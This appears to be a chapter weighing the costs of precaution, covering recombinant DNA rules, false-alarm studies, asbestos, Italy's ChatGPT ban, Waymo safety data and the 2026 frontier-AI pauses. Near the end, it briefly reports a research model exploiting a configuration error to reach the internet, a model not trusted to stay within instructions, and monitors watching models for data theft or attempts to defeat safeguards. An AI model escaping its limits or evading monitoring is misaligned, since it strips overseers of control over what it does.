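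Genentech's bacteria made human insulin in September 1978, while the strict guidelines were still in force. The company might have succeeded sooner under looser rules, but the artificial gene it used also had a technical advantage. Natural animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria can't edit out, so scientists needed either an artificial gene or a copy with the interruptions already removed. Diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so even a delay of a year or two would probably have caused few deaths.

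Yi argues that without Asilomar, another group might have won the race. That would have mattered much more to Boyer and his rivals than to patients.

### A patent in the middle of the pause

The moratorium did little to delay the technology's commercial development. In May 1974 Niels Reimers, the head of patent licensing at Stanford, read a newspaper article about bacteria that might make insulin. He persuaded Cohen to cooperate, and Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method that November, four months after Cohen and Boyer had signed the letter calling for a pause.

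The letter did not mention patents, so the application did not violate it. Still, colleagues could reasonably ask why two people urging others to slow down were claiming ownership of the technique. Morrow and another collaborator, Robert Helling, refused to sign statements that they were not co-inventors. Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the safety talks, and most of the scientists at Asilomar seem not to have known about it. Cohen later defended the patent as a way to make companies follow the NIH guidelines.

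The patent office accepted most of the claims about the method on 31 March 1975, about a month after Asilomar. Local rules do not seem to have done the industry lasting harm either. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research for three months in 1976 and then became the first city to pass its own law on recombinant DNA. Greater Boston now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, and *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that its local regulations helped make the industry possible. The cluster might have formed anyway because of Harvard and MIT, but its success makes it hard to argue that the rules drove the industry away.

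### Money and time

Some of the costs are easier to quantify. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg planned a special containment building at about $2 million, with running costs of about $1 million a year. It was ready in November 1977, but by November 1980 the German rules had loosened so much that nobody had asked to use it at P4, the highest containment level. Scientists crowded in to do less hazardous work instead, and by 1981 the laboratory's director thought it was probably the busiest part of the site.

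The controversy also took up a great deal of senior scientists' time. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975, estimated that he spent at least half his time on recombinant DNA from 1976 to 1978. Berg travelled the country to speak to city councils and university boards. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, and one proposal would have punished violations of the NIH guidelines with prison. None became law, but scientists had to keep testifying against them.

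### The experiments that tested the fear

A few early results suggested that cloned viruses were less dangerous than people had feared. Szeto, Hamer and colleagues reported in *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli* (April 1977) that bacteria had faithfully copied the DNA of a plant virus, but that the cloned DNA did not infect test plants.

The most important tests used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists, began planning one in February 1976. Its scientists joined polyoma DNA to bacterial DNA and measured how well the combined molecules infected mouse cells. All were less infective than polyoma DNA alone, most of them much less. In the United States, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH gave mice live bacteria carrying polyoma DNA, and the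 bacteria did not infect them.

Despite these results, cloned tumour-virus DNA can still be harmful. In *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments*, researchers grew the complete polyoma DNA in χ1776, extracted it and added it to rat cells in a dish, where it efficiently caused the uncontrolled growth typical of cancer. The danger is low because the DNA is unlikely to get out of a living bacterium and into an animal's cells.

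The safety rules also slowed the tests of whether they were needed. EMBO had to get British regulators to approve its plan and work with a high-security government laboratory at Porton Down, and the experiment took about two years. In the preface to his memoir of the controversy, Fredrickson writes that the rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

The polyoma tests therefore came too late to explain the first big relaxation, which owed more to a meeting of virologists that the NIH and EMBO convened at Ascot, England, in January 1978. The virologists concluded that cloning a virus's DNA was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less so. Laboratories already handled these viruses, so demanding much stricter precautions for their DNA made little sense. The NIH adopted most of the group's recommendations that December, and the new guidelines suggested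 that anyone who wanted special precautions should justify them.

EMBO had an interest in looser rules, because its members wanted to do these experiments and feared that Europe would fall behind. But the polyoma results supported this position, and by February 1980 EMBO's advisers were citing those results in a call for "a radical simplification" of the rules. The NIH had moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of precaution the month before.

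The Ascot argument relied largely on what virologists already knew about viruses, so a similar meeting might have reached much the same conclusion a year or two earlier. The scientists at Asilomar had less of the relevant expertise. John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, thought most of them knew almost nothing about how *E. coli* causes disease.

### What the participants and historians concluded

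Watson turned against the moratorium soon after signing the letter. He called it "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of", and in 1977 he wrote that the whole affair was "hopelessly overblown". He was right about the danger, but he had said at Asilomar that nobody could measure the risks, so he seems to have been right partly by luck.

Berg's view changed more than once. In 1977 he told a senator that the episode had become "nightmarish and disastrous", and a year later he drafted a new letter saying that more than 250 studies had found no sign of harm. By 1995 he was defending the original decision. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) accept that the people who saw no risk were almost certainly right, since scientists had by then done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. But they argue that the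 precautions were prudent given the uncertainty, and that conducting the process openly helped prevent restrictive national laws.

The argument about national laws is debatable. Congress might have imposed harsher rules if the scientists had said nothing and a journalist had raised the alarm, but much of the political pressure began when newspapers reported what the scientists had said at Asilomar.

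LeRoy Walters, an ethicist at Georgetown University, gave the best-known estimate of the delay in his December 2000 foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He thinks Asilomar and the NIH committee probably set the research back by "2 or 3 years at the most", and he calls the caution, at least in part, "arguably a prudent response". He gives no calculation, and he had served three terms on the committee. Still, his upper limit is plausible, because the first guidelines were in force for about that long.

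Grace concludes that the feared dangers were close to non-existent, but that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known this. Grace also points out that it can be reasonable to prepare for a catastrophe even if it probably won't happen. Laboratories also became safer in general. The fast-growing field had attracted many people with no training in handling microbes, and some of them drew liquids into glass tubes by mouth. When Berg had his own staff tested in the early 1970s, all of them had antibodies to SV40, which showed that the virus had been getting out of test tubes and into people, though none had fallen ill.

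### Does it belong among the costly cases?

Recombinant DNA is the clearest false alarm of the three technologies. Most experiments with it have gone on safely for decades since the rules were relaxed, whereas nuclear power's safety record comes from reactors that ran under strict rules. Fear plainly caused the restrictions, although scientists' wish to avoid legal liability and government control helped shape them. The evidence that the restrictions did great harm is much weaker.

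Even a delay of two or three years can do serious harm if the technology is valuable enough. Suppose that medicines made with recombinant DNA eventually save 100,000 lives a year, a figure invented for illustration. If the rules had made every one of those medicines two years late, about 200,000 more people would have died.

There is little sign that the rules delayed medicines by anything like that long. Genentech made insulin under the strictest guidelines, and patenting and investment went ahead. Berg and Singer say that useful products took longer than scientists had predicted because the experiments proved harder. Two years lost on a virus experiment may therefore have delayed later treatments by much less, since other technical problems would have held them up anyway.

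On this evidence, the moratorium and the guidelines are not among the cases where precaution did serious harm. They delayed some valuable research, perhaps by several years for tumour viruses, and took a lot of scientists' time. But no one has traced a substantial loss of life to them, and the safeguards were loose enough by the early 1980s that the harm could not keep growing.

The controversy may have done more lasting harm outside the laboratory. Berg and Singer complain that government agencies judged the technique's products by special criteria because the early debate had focused on its novelty. A plant with one precisely known genetic change could face stricter requirements than a conventionally bred plant with many unknown ones. If the scientists' warning helped establish this practice, it is partly responsible for the losses from restricting GM crops. Its share is probably small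 in the cases with the best evidence, since the Australian states were worried about export markets and Kenya's cabinet was reacting to a study of rats.

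## How common costly false alarms are

Critics of precaution chose nuclear power, GM crops and recombinant DNA as examples after it was clear that none had caused the disaster people feared. Someone could just as easily choose asbestos, leaded petrol and thalidomide to argue that societies act too late. Neither set of examples shows how often warnings are wrong, or how often the wrong ones are expensive. A few researchers have tried to measure this.

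### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The best-known count comes from Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature for cases in which someone had accused regulators of overreacting, and interviewed experts on regulation. They found 88 such cases and accepted only four as real false alarms.

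Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter from 2013, explain the method. To count as a "regulatory false positive", a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have acted to reduce a suspected risk, and later evidence must show with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. They looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, then for journal articles. If expert panels disagreed, they usually rejected the case. Their full list gives these totals:

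| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine |
| The critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Some of the rejected cases were still false alarms that did harm. After a small study in 1998 suggested that the MMR vaccine might cause autism, many British parents refused it, although health agencies kept recommending it. Bendectin, a medicine for morning sickness, is another rejected case, because no regulator banned it. Its manufacturer took it off the American market in 1983 because of lawsuits, and a drug with the same ingredients returned only in 2013.

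### The four that qualified

Only two of the four accepted cases involved restricting a technology. One was saccharin, an artificial sweetener. The United States required warning labels on it in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later found that the mechanism behind those cancers doesn't seem to apply to humans. The other was food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after animal studies found fewer surviving offspring. They began approving new uses in the 1980s, after reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. By one government estimate, irradiating a tenth of American poultry could save up to $50 million a year, but only if shoppers buy it, and many have been reluctant.

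In the third case, the US Department of Agriculture had extra corn planted in 1971 because it expected a fungal disease to ruin much of the harvest again. The disease returned but did far less damage.

The fourth was a vaccination campaign. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus that resembled the deadly strain of 1918, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because the vaccine seemed to raise the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, at least fivefold. They had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The epidemic never came, and the campaign cost roughly $220 million, including the lawsuits that followed.

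The decision may still have been reasonable. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion and about 33,000 lives. If the vaccine could have prevented half the financial loss from a similar pandemic, the programme was worth its cost when

probability of a pandemic > $220 million ÷ $1,950 million ≈ 11%.

Experts at the time had good reason to think the chance was higher than that, since every new flu strain they knew of had led to a major epidemic. But one adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. The committee never properly discussed this option, which would have avoided most of the side effects.

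### Would nuclear power or GM crops count?

Hansen and Tickner reject nuclear power as a false alarm because its defenders consider only accidents and radiation, and ignore radioactive waste and the high cost of the electricity. They add that the United States never formally banned new reactors, so the case would fail the first condition too. The high cost helps explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors, but it isn't a danger the public needed protection from.

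Germany's nuclear phase-out meets the first condition, because the reactors were closed by law. It would still fail the second, because reactors can melt down. Critics of the phase-out argue that this risk was much smaller than the harm from burning coal instead, but the definition depends only on whether a risk exists. A precaution can therefore cause far more deaths than it prevents and still not count as a false positive, as long as there was some real danger.

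GM crops are on the list twice, once in general and once for the worry that Bt corn might harm monarch butterflies, both under "the jury is still out". Among individual governments' decisions, Kenya's ban should qualify as a false alarm, because the government was reacting to a claim about cancer that the evidence doesn't support. The Australian moratoria would not, because the states were worried about exports. The recombinant DNA rules would probably qualify too, but they aren't among the 88 cases, so the list is incomplete.

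In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply in the same journal, Cox (2007) objects that the criteria could make even a nonexistent risk count as "real". Cox says Hansen and colleagues sometimes treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. The acid rain verdict illustrates a related problem. Critics had claimed that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A government assessment found damage in certain sensitive mountain forests but not in most others, and that was enough for the risk to count as real.

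The count of four false positives is therefore probably too low. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be false positives, the total would rise to 36, or 41% of the list. But even a correct verdict on every case wouldn't tell us how often precaution is mistaken, because the list is made up of 88 accusations of overreaction, not warnings or regulations in general. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but the list doesn't support that comparison because it was never meant to include missed warnings.

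The study is better evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. Of the 88 entries, 28 cite the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. Hansen and Tickner accept two of those 28 as false alarms, saccharin and food irradiation, and judge six to be real risks, including asbestos in schools. Other critics had listed global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer, which even a reader who shares Cox's doubts would probably not count as false alarms.

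### Missed warnings and their costs

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects 14 histories of hazards that governments recognised too late. A second volume in 2013, which includes Hansen and Tickner's chapter, added 20 case studies, according to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*. For the first volume, the agency invited people from industry to submit examples of false alarms. Some recommended the American council's book but did not accept an invitation to present its half-dozen strongest cases.

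Asbestos is the best-documented missed warning. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the "evil effects" of asbestos dust in 1898, and a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among textile workers in 1906. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but prosecuted only two offenders before 1968. By the mid-1960s most experts accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year. Britain did not ban all asbestos until the late 1990s.

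*Asbestos*, a chapter by Gee and Greenberg in the first volume, cites a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos deaths in western Europe over the following 35 years. That is 7,000 to 11,000 a year, about ten times the toll that researchers attribute to Germany's reactor closures. At €1 million per life, 400,000 deaths come to €400 billion.

Earlier action could not have prevented all of these deaths, because many people had already breathed in the dust. A Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of the country's 52,600 expected victims and saved 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion) in building and compensation costs. The study was done for Greenpeace, and like the estimates for nuclear power, it depends on assumptions about what would have happened under a different policy. Asbestos also insulated boilers and protected buildings from fire, so a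 full calculation would subtract the loss of these uses from the benefits of an earlier ban. But good substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s. Mesothelioma also has few causes other than asbestos, so its victims are much easier to count than people who die from coal smoke.

The damage from leaded petrol was less visible. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would collect along busy roads. By 1925, at least 11 workers who made or studied the additive had died. Oil and car companies nevertheless assured the public that the petrol was safe, and governments took another 50 to 70 years to phase it out, even though an alcohol additive worked as well.

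At its peak in the 1970s, leaded petrol released about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in the United States and a similar amount in Europe. The lead in children's blood fell quickly once leaded petrol was gone. Lead can permanently reduce a child's intelligence and attention span, even at doses too low to cause obvious symptoms. Small losses to many millions of children add up to a large harm, but few of them could ever prove that petrol had caused their loss.

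### Benefits that never arrived

Supporters of precaution compiled both collections. Tickner had co-edited a book on putting the precautionary principle into practice before he joined the study of the 88 cases. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most of its contributors took part in the events they describe. Joe Farman, for example, discovered the hole in the ozone layer and later wrote about ozone-destroying chemicals for the agency. This involvement makes the histories better informed, but it could also have influenced which cases the agency chose and how the contributors judged them.

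Critics also argue that the harm from precaution is unusually hard to see. People with mesothelioma have a diagnosis and sometimes a compensation claim, but nobody can identify the patient who would have lived if a medicine had arrived two years earlier. The agency takes the opposite view in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*, repeating its earlier claim that the costs of prevention are "usually tangible, clearly allocated and often short term". That is true of a factory's bill for dust filters, but not of the benefits lost when nobody develops a product because approval would take too long. A survey of past regulations would find costs like the filter bill much more easily than those lost benefits.

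Hansen and Tickner make the imbalance worse by crediting false alarms with some useful side effects. They note that the trouble over saccharin encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners, and that the swine flu campaign improved disease monitoring. These were real gains, but the same money and effort might have produced larger ones elsewhere.

### Technologies that societies turned down

One project does look for benefits that never arrived. AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, collects cases in which someone had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of harm it might do to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what was lost in the three cases it has investigated:

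| Technology | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a COVID-19 vaccine | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total |

The vaccine estimate is an example of the harm that delay in approving a medicine can do. In an ordinary trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait for some to catch the disease. A trial that deliberately infects volunteers gives an answer much sooner. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of interim findings from April 2023, suggests that trials of this second kind might have brought COVID-19 vaccination forward by more than a month. Even the lowest estimate, 100,000 lives, is close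 to Olvera's total for Golden Rice. However, faster approval saves lives only if factories can also supply the doses sooner.

Economists have made similar complaints about ordinary drug approval since the 1970s, when some blamed strict American rules from 1962 for a sharp fall in the number of new medicines. Congress passed those rules after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An American reviewer had delayed its approval to ask for more evidence. Leaving thalidomide out of a list of delayed medicines would be as one-sided as listing only missed warnings.

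AI Impacts finds that social norms can stop a valuable technology, especially when regulation backs them up. Scientists have a lot of influence early on. Few of them studied geoengineering until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and the number of papers then rose more than twentyfold in two years. Restricting a technology also slows its improvement, because engineers get less practice. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful.

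Some of the findings go too far. AI Impacts says that safety oversight made American reactors ten times as expensive to build. That attributes almost the whole increase to regulation, but interest rates, poor management and other problems also contributed. AI Impacts is more careful about its main conclusion, and says the biggest reason to doubt it is that nobody knows who would have gained from these technologies. A company's decision not to pursue a technology is weak evidence of restraint if the company couldn't have made much money from it.

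AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* can't be used to estimate how often restraint is a mistake, and it wasn't designed for that. Its researchers find cases by brainstorming and asking around, then choose promising ones. Their list of cases still to investigate includes GM crops, but also biological weapons and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, both of which societies had good reasons to give up.

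### What a fair sample would require

A fair sample would include warnings regardless of what happened afterwards. The closest attempt is a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, which Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews. Mazur took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had listed in 1977, and checked them against later evidence. Eighteen warnings were valid and 13 were not. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* lists asbestos, thalidomide, cyclamate sweeteners and the storage of radioactive waste among the cases.

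So 42% of the warnings were wrong, a far higher share than the four in 88 that Hansen and colleagues accepted as false alarms. With only 31 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to 60%. The uncertainty is even greater because Lawless's list probably wasn't a random sample, since quickly forgotten alarms were less likely to be on it. Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions than from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to whether it was valid.

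Mazur's figures don't show how much the false alarms cost, but they allow a simple calculation. If governments had acted on all 31 warnings, they would have come out ahead as long as

13 × average cost of a needless precaution < 18 × average net benefit of a justified one,

which means that a needless precaution could cost up to about 1.4 times what a justified one saved. The averages matter as much as the error rate, and one case as large as asbestos could outweigh dozens of small mistakes.

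To do better, researchers would have to choose the warnings before anyone knew the outcomes, for example by taking every new hazard that scientists reported to a regulator in a given year. They would record what the government did about each hazard and exactly what harm the scientists predicted, so that nobody could redefine the harm later. They would then have to wait, possibly for decades, because some harms appear slowly. Mesothelioma appears about 40 years after exposure on average, so a ten-year study of asbestos would have missed most of the deaths.

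The researchers would also need judges from both sides, because people disagree about which alarms were false. In 1959 Americans were warned that some cranberries carried traces of a weedkiller that might cause cancer. The review of Mazur's book calls this a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner say the question is still open. Finally, the researchers would have to estimate both what people lost while they waited for a restricted product and the harm that the restriction prevented. Even then, most of the sample would probably be food additives, medicines and industrial chemicals. It would contain few warnings of a worldwide catastrophe, so it would provide little evidence of how often those are wrong.

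## What caution about AI has cost so far

AI is too new for researchers to study the effects of restricting it using decades of death records, as they have with coal and asbestos. But governments and companies have already restricted some AI systems, and economists have measured what followed one of those restrictions, Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. It saw no legal basis for OpenAI to collect so much personal data for training. The chatbot returned on 28 April, after OpenAI met the regulator's demands, according to Fortune (2023).

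Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, looked at computer programmers, because much of their work leaves a public record on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They followed more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France and calculated

effect of the ban = change in Italy − change in Austria and France.

The subtraction removes anything that affected all three countries at once, such as the approach of Easter.

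They compared the last Monday and Tuesday before the ban with the first Monday and Tuesday after it. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points. The average was 2.4%, so this was a drop of about half. The paper's abstract calls it a 50% fall in output, which is much too broad, because the same programmers' total activity did not change significantly, and neither did two wider measures of their output. Programmers without an organisation showed no effect. The drop in releases was no longer detectable over the next three working days.

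Many Italians got around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped after the ban began, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the time people spent on these workarounds probably explained the drop in releases.

They later replaced this paper with a larger one that reached a different result. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used data on more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and looked at the four working days before and after the ban began. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output, except that the programmers resolved fewer of the bugs and requests that GitHub calls issues. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT.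 They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, though the effect then shrank. Experienced programmers did slightly worse at routine tasks.

One explanation is that ChatGPT was still bad at programming. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong, and users missed the mistakes 39% of the time. Beginners would have had the most trouble spotting them. But the data can't rule out that ChatGPT was just a distraction.

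So the measured loss from the ban is close to nothing, but the measurement covers only one profession over a few days. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an assistant built for code, and rival chatbots. The result is also a poor guide to the effect of a ban today, because programmers now hand whole tasks to AI systems and would lose much more if those systems disappeared overnight.

The cost of other European rules also depends on what substitutes are available. If a company launches a product late in Europe because of privacy or safety law, Europeans lose the difference between that product and the best one they can already use, for as long as the delay lasts. The company also pays lawyers and engineers to comply, although it would have done some of the same testing anyway. Adding up companies' compliance bills would therefore overstate that part of the cost, and it would miss the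 products that companies decided not to offer in Europe. Neither Italian study attempts such a total.

### Driverless cars and the cost of waiting

Driverless cars are the closest parallel to nuclear power, because their failures make headlines while the human-driven cars they would replace kill people every day. Crashes on American roads killed 35,200 people in 2015.

RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimated how many lives the United States would lose by delaying driverless cars until they were nearly perfect. It compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The model covered 500 scenarios, which varied how the cars were introduced, how widely people used them and how fast they improved. Early release could save thousands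 of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In the long run it saved more lives than waiting under every combination of conditions they tried, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

It may seem odd that a car only slightly safer than a person could save so many. If such cars did a tenth of all American driving, they would prevent

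35,200 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 350 deaths a year,

or about 5,000 over 15 years. If they were 90% safer, the same number of cars would prevent about 3,200 a year. Much of the long-run benefit in the model therefore comes from learning, since cars that are on the road sooner also become very safe sooner.

That assumption could be wrong. Companies can also learn from simulations and from test cars with a person behind the wheel, so waiting might delay improvement less. Early release could backfire if a few terrible crashes turned the public against driverless cars, as reactor accidents helped turn it against nuclear power. The figures are forecasts, like those for Golden Rice, and Kalra and Groves made them before any company ran a large driverless service.

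Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The table uses Waymo's own figures to compare its cars' crash rates with those of people driving in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
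| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Over the whole distance, that comes to 841 fewer crashes with an injury, 55 of them serious or fatal.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, and it raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police. That adjustment is reasonable, and without it the difference would still be about 74%. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a harder problem in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so versions that are no longer on the road drove many of the miles.

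The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for an ordinary driver to report. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction at 81% for injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure, and at 68% for all crashes that a person would normally report. The 68% figure is based on only 64 crashes, and the results by city range from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, because companies don't have to publish it.

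### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Six days earlier, three of them had driven into a closed construction area on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, one had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city, according to Sataua.

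The 82% figure doesn't show that the ban was a mistake, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. The insurers' study can't settle the question either, because it ends in 2024 and Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. A car could drive safely at city junctions, where most injury crashes happen, and still be dangerous at high speed among road workers.

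The ban responded to a real danger. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction. After Waymo made changes and gradually brought freeway rides back from late July, the cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo says the latest incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so regulators acted before anyone was hurt, but they had seen the cars repeat a specific error that could easily kill somebody.

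The loss depends on what passengers do instead. Some will take a Waymo on city streets, where the company still provides more than half a million rides a week. Others will drive or hire a human driver. If human drivers replaced Waymo on city streets, the rates in the table imply 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles. A ban that removed ten million of those miles each month would therefore lead to about 31 more injury crashes a month, two of them serious. The same calculation isn't possible for freeways without a fair comparison of crash rates there.

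The larger question is how many lives a faster rollout would have saved since 2017. Waymo's cars have so far driven less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year, so the 55 serious crashes they have avoided are far below RAND's forecasts. It isn't clear that caution kept the mileage so low. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022, so regulators there did not wait for the cars to be perfect. The cost of the cars and the work of preparing for each new city could also have limited Waymo's growth, just as the technology itself accounted for part of Golden Rice's delay.

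### The pauses and restricted releases of 2026

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, faced few restrictions until 2026, when two leading companies began to hold back their own models.

| Restriction | Length |
|---|---|
| Anthropic offers Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | April to June, when it released a safer version |
| OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
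| OpenAI puts its largest planned training run of this kind on hold | Still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Began in September; over by 24 October |
| OpenAI delays the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced on 28 September; a newer version was public by mid-November |

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos because the model was unusually good at hacking, and let them use it to find flaws in their own software. When Anthropic released a safer version in June, one of its managers described the company as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

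In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It did so after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously capable at cyberattacks. The September pause followed the discovery that a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards now in place. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks and the company was not satisfied that it would stay within its instructions, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

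No one seems to have published an independent estimate of what any of this cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that securing its research systems "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but puts no sum on either. It does give a figure for monitoring. Automated systems now watch for signs that a model is stealing data or trying to defeat its safeguards, and they use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity they watch. If a fixed set of computers did nothing except run monitored models, the share left for the models themselves would be

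1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83%,

so they would get about 17% less work done. The true loss across the company is smaller, because training also involves a lot of computing that needs no such monitoring. Any business running software that might break into other computers would probably want some monitoring anyway.

OpenAI has also said pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). That may be a serious loss for OpenAI, but it isn't the same as a loss for society, because a customer who switches to a rival's model still gets most of the benefit, and the rival gains the revenue OpenAI loses. Society loses only to the extent that the rival's model is worse or useful research is delayed.

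### From a diagnosis test to lives saved

People who expect AI to save many lives often point to medicine, where delaying AI could do harm. Suppose an AI system and a group of doctors are given the same simulated emergency cases, and the system diagnoses 80% of them correctly while the doctors diagnose 50%.

That would be a large difference. If a country has a million such cases a year, the scores imply 300,000 more correct diagnoses, provided doctors always follow the system. This doesn't mean that keeping the system out of hospitals kills 30% of emergency patients. The table shows how quickly the total can shrink. Its numbers, like the two scores, are invented.

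| Step | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Patients who get a correct diagnosis only with the AI system | 300,000 |
| A specialist or a later test would have found the problem in time for two thirds of them | 100,000 |
| 5% of the rest would die without the correct diagnosis | 5,000 |
| Treatment would save half of those | 2,500 |
| A fifth of hospitals adopt the system in the first year | 500 |

The real total could be much higher or lower. Doctors might ignore the system's advice when it is right, or follow it when it is wrong. It might order more tests, some of which would injure patients. Simulated cases have a known answer, but many people who go to a hospital have nothing seriously wrong, so a system that is good at finding rare diseases might also diagnose them in people who don't have them. The best way to find out would be to introduce the system in randomly chosen hospitals and compare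 their deaths, serious complications and unnecessary procedures with those in the other hospitals.

Restricting use of the system would have very different effects from pausing the training of its successor. In the example, a rule that kept the system out of hospitals for a year would lead to 500 deaths. During a pause in training, hospitals that already have the system could keep using it, and patients would lose only the improvement from the next model. If that model raised the score from 80% to 82%, the same calculation gives about 33 more lives saved a year, so every 11 days of delay would lead to about one death.

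However, a pause might also make every later model 11 days late. If medical AI eventually saved 100,000 lives a year, again an invented figure, a permanent 11-day delay would mean about 3,000 more deaths. A short pause may not delay everything after it, because engineers can use the time for other research and hospitals may take years to adopt a new model whenever it arrives.

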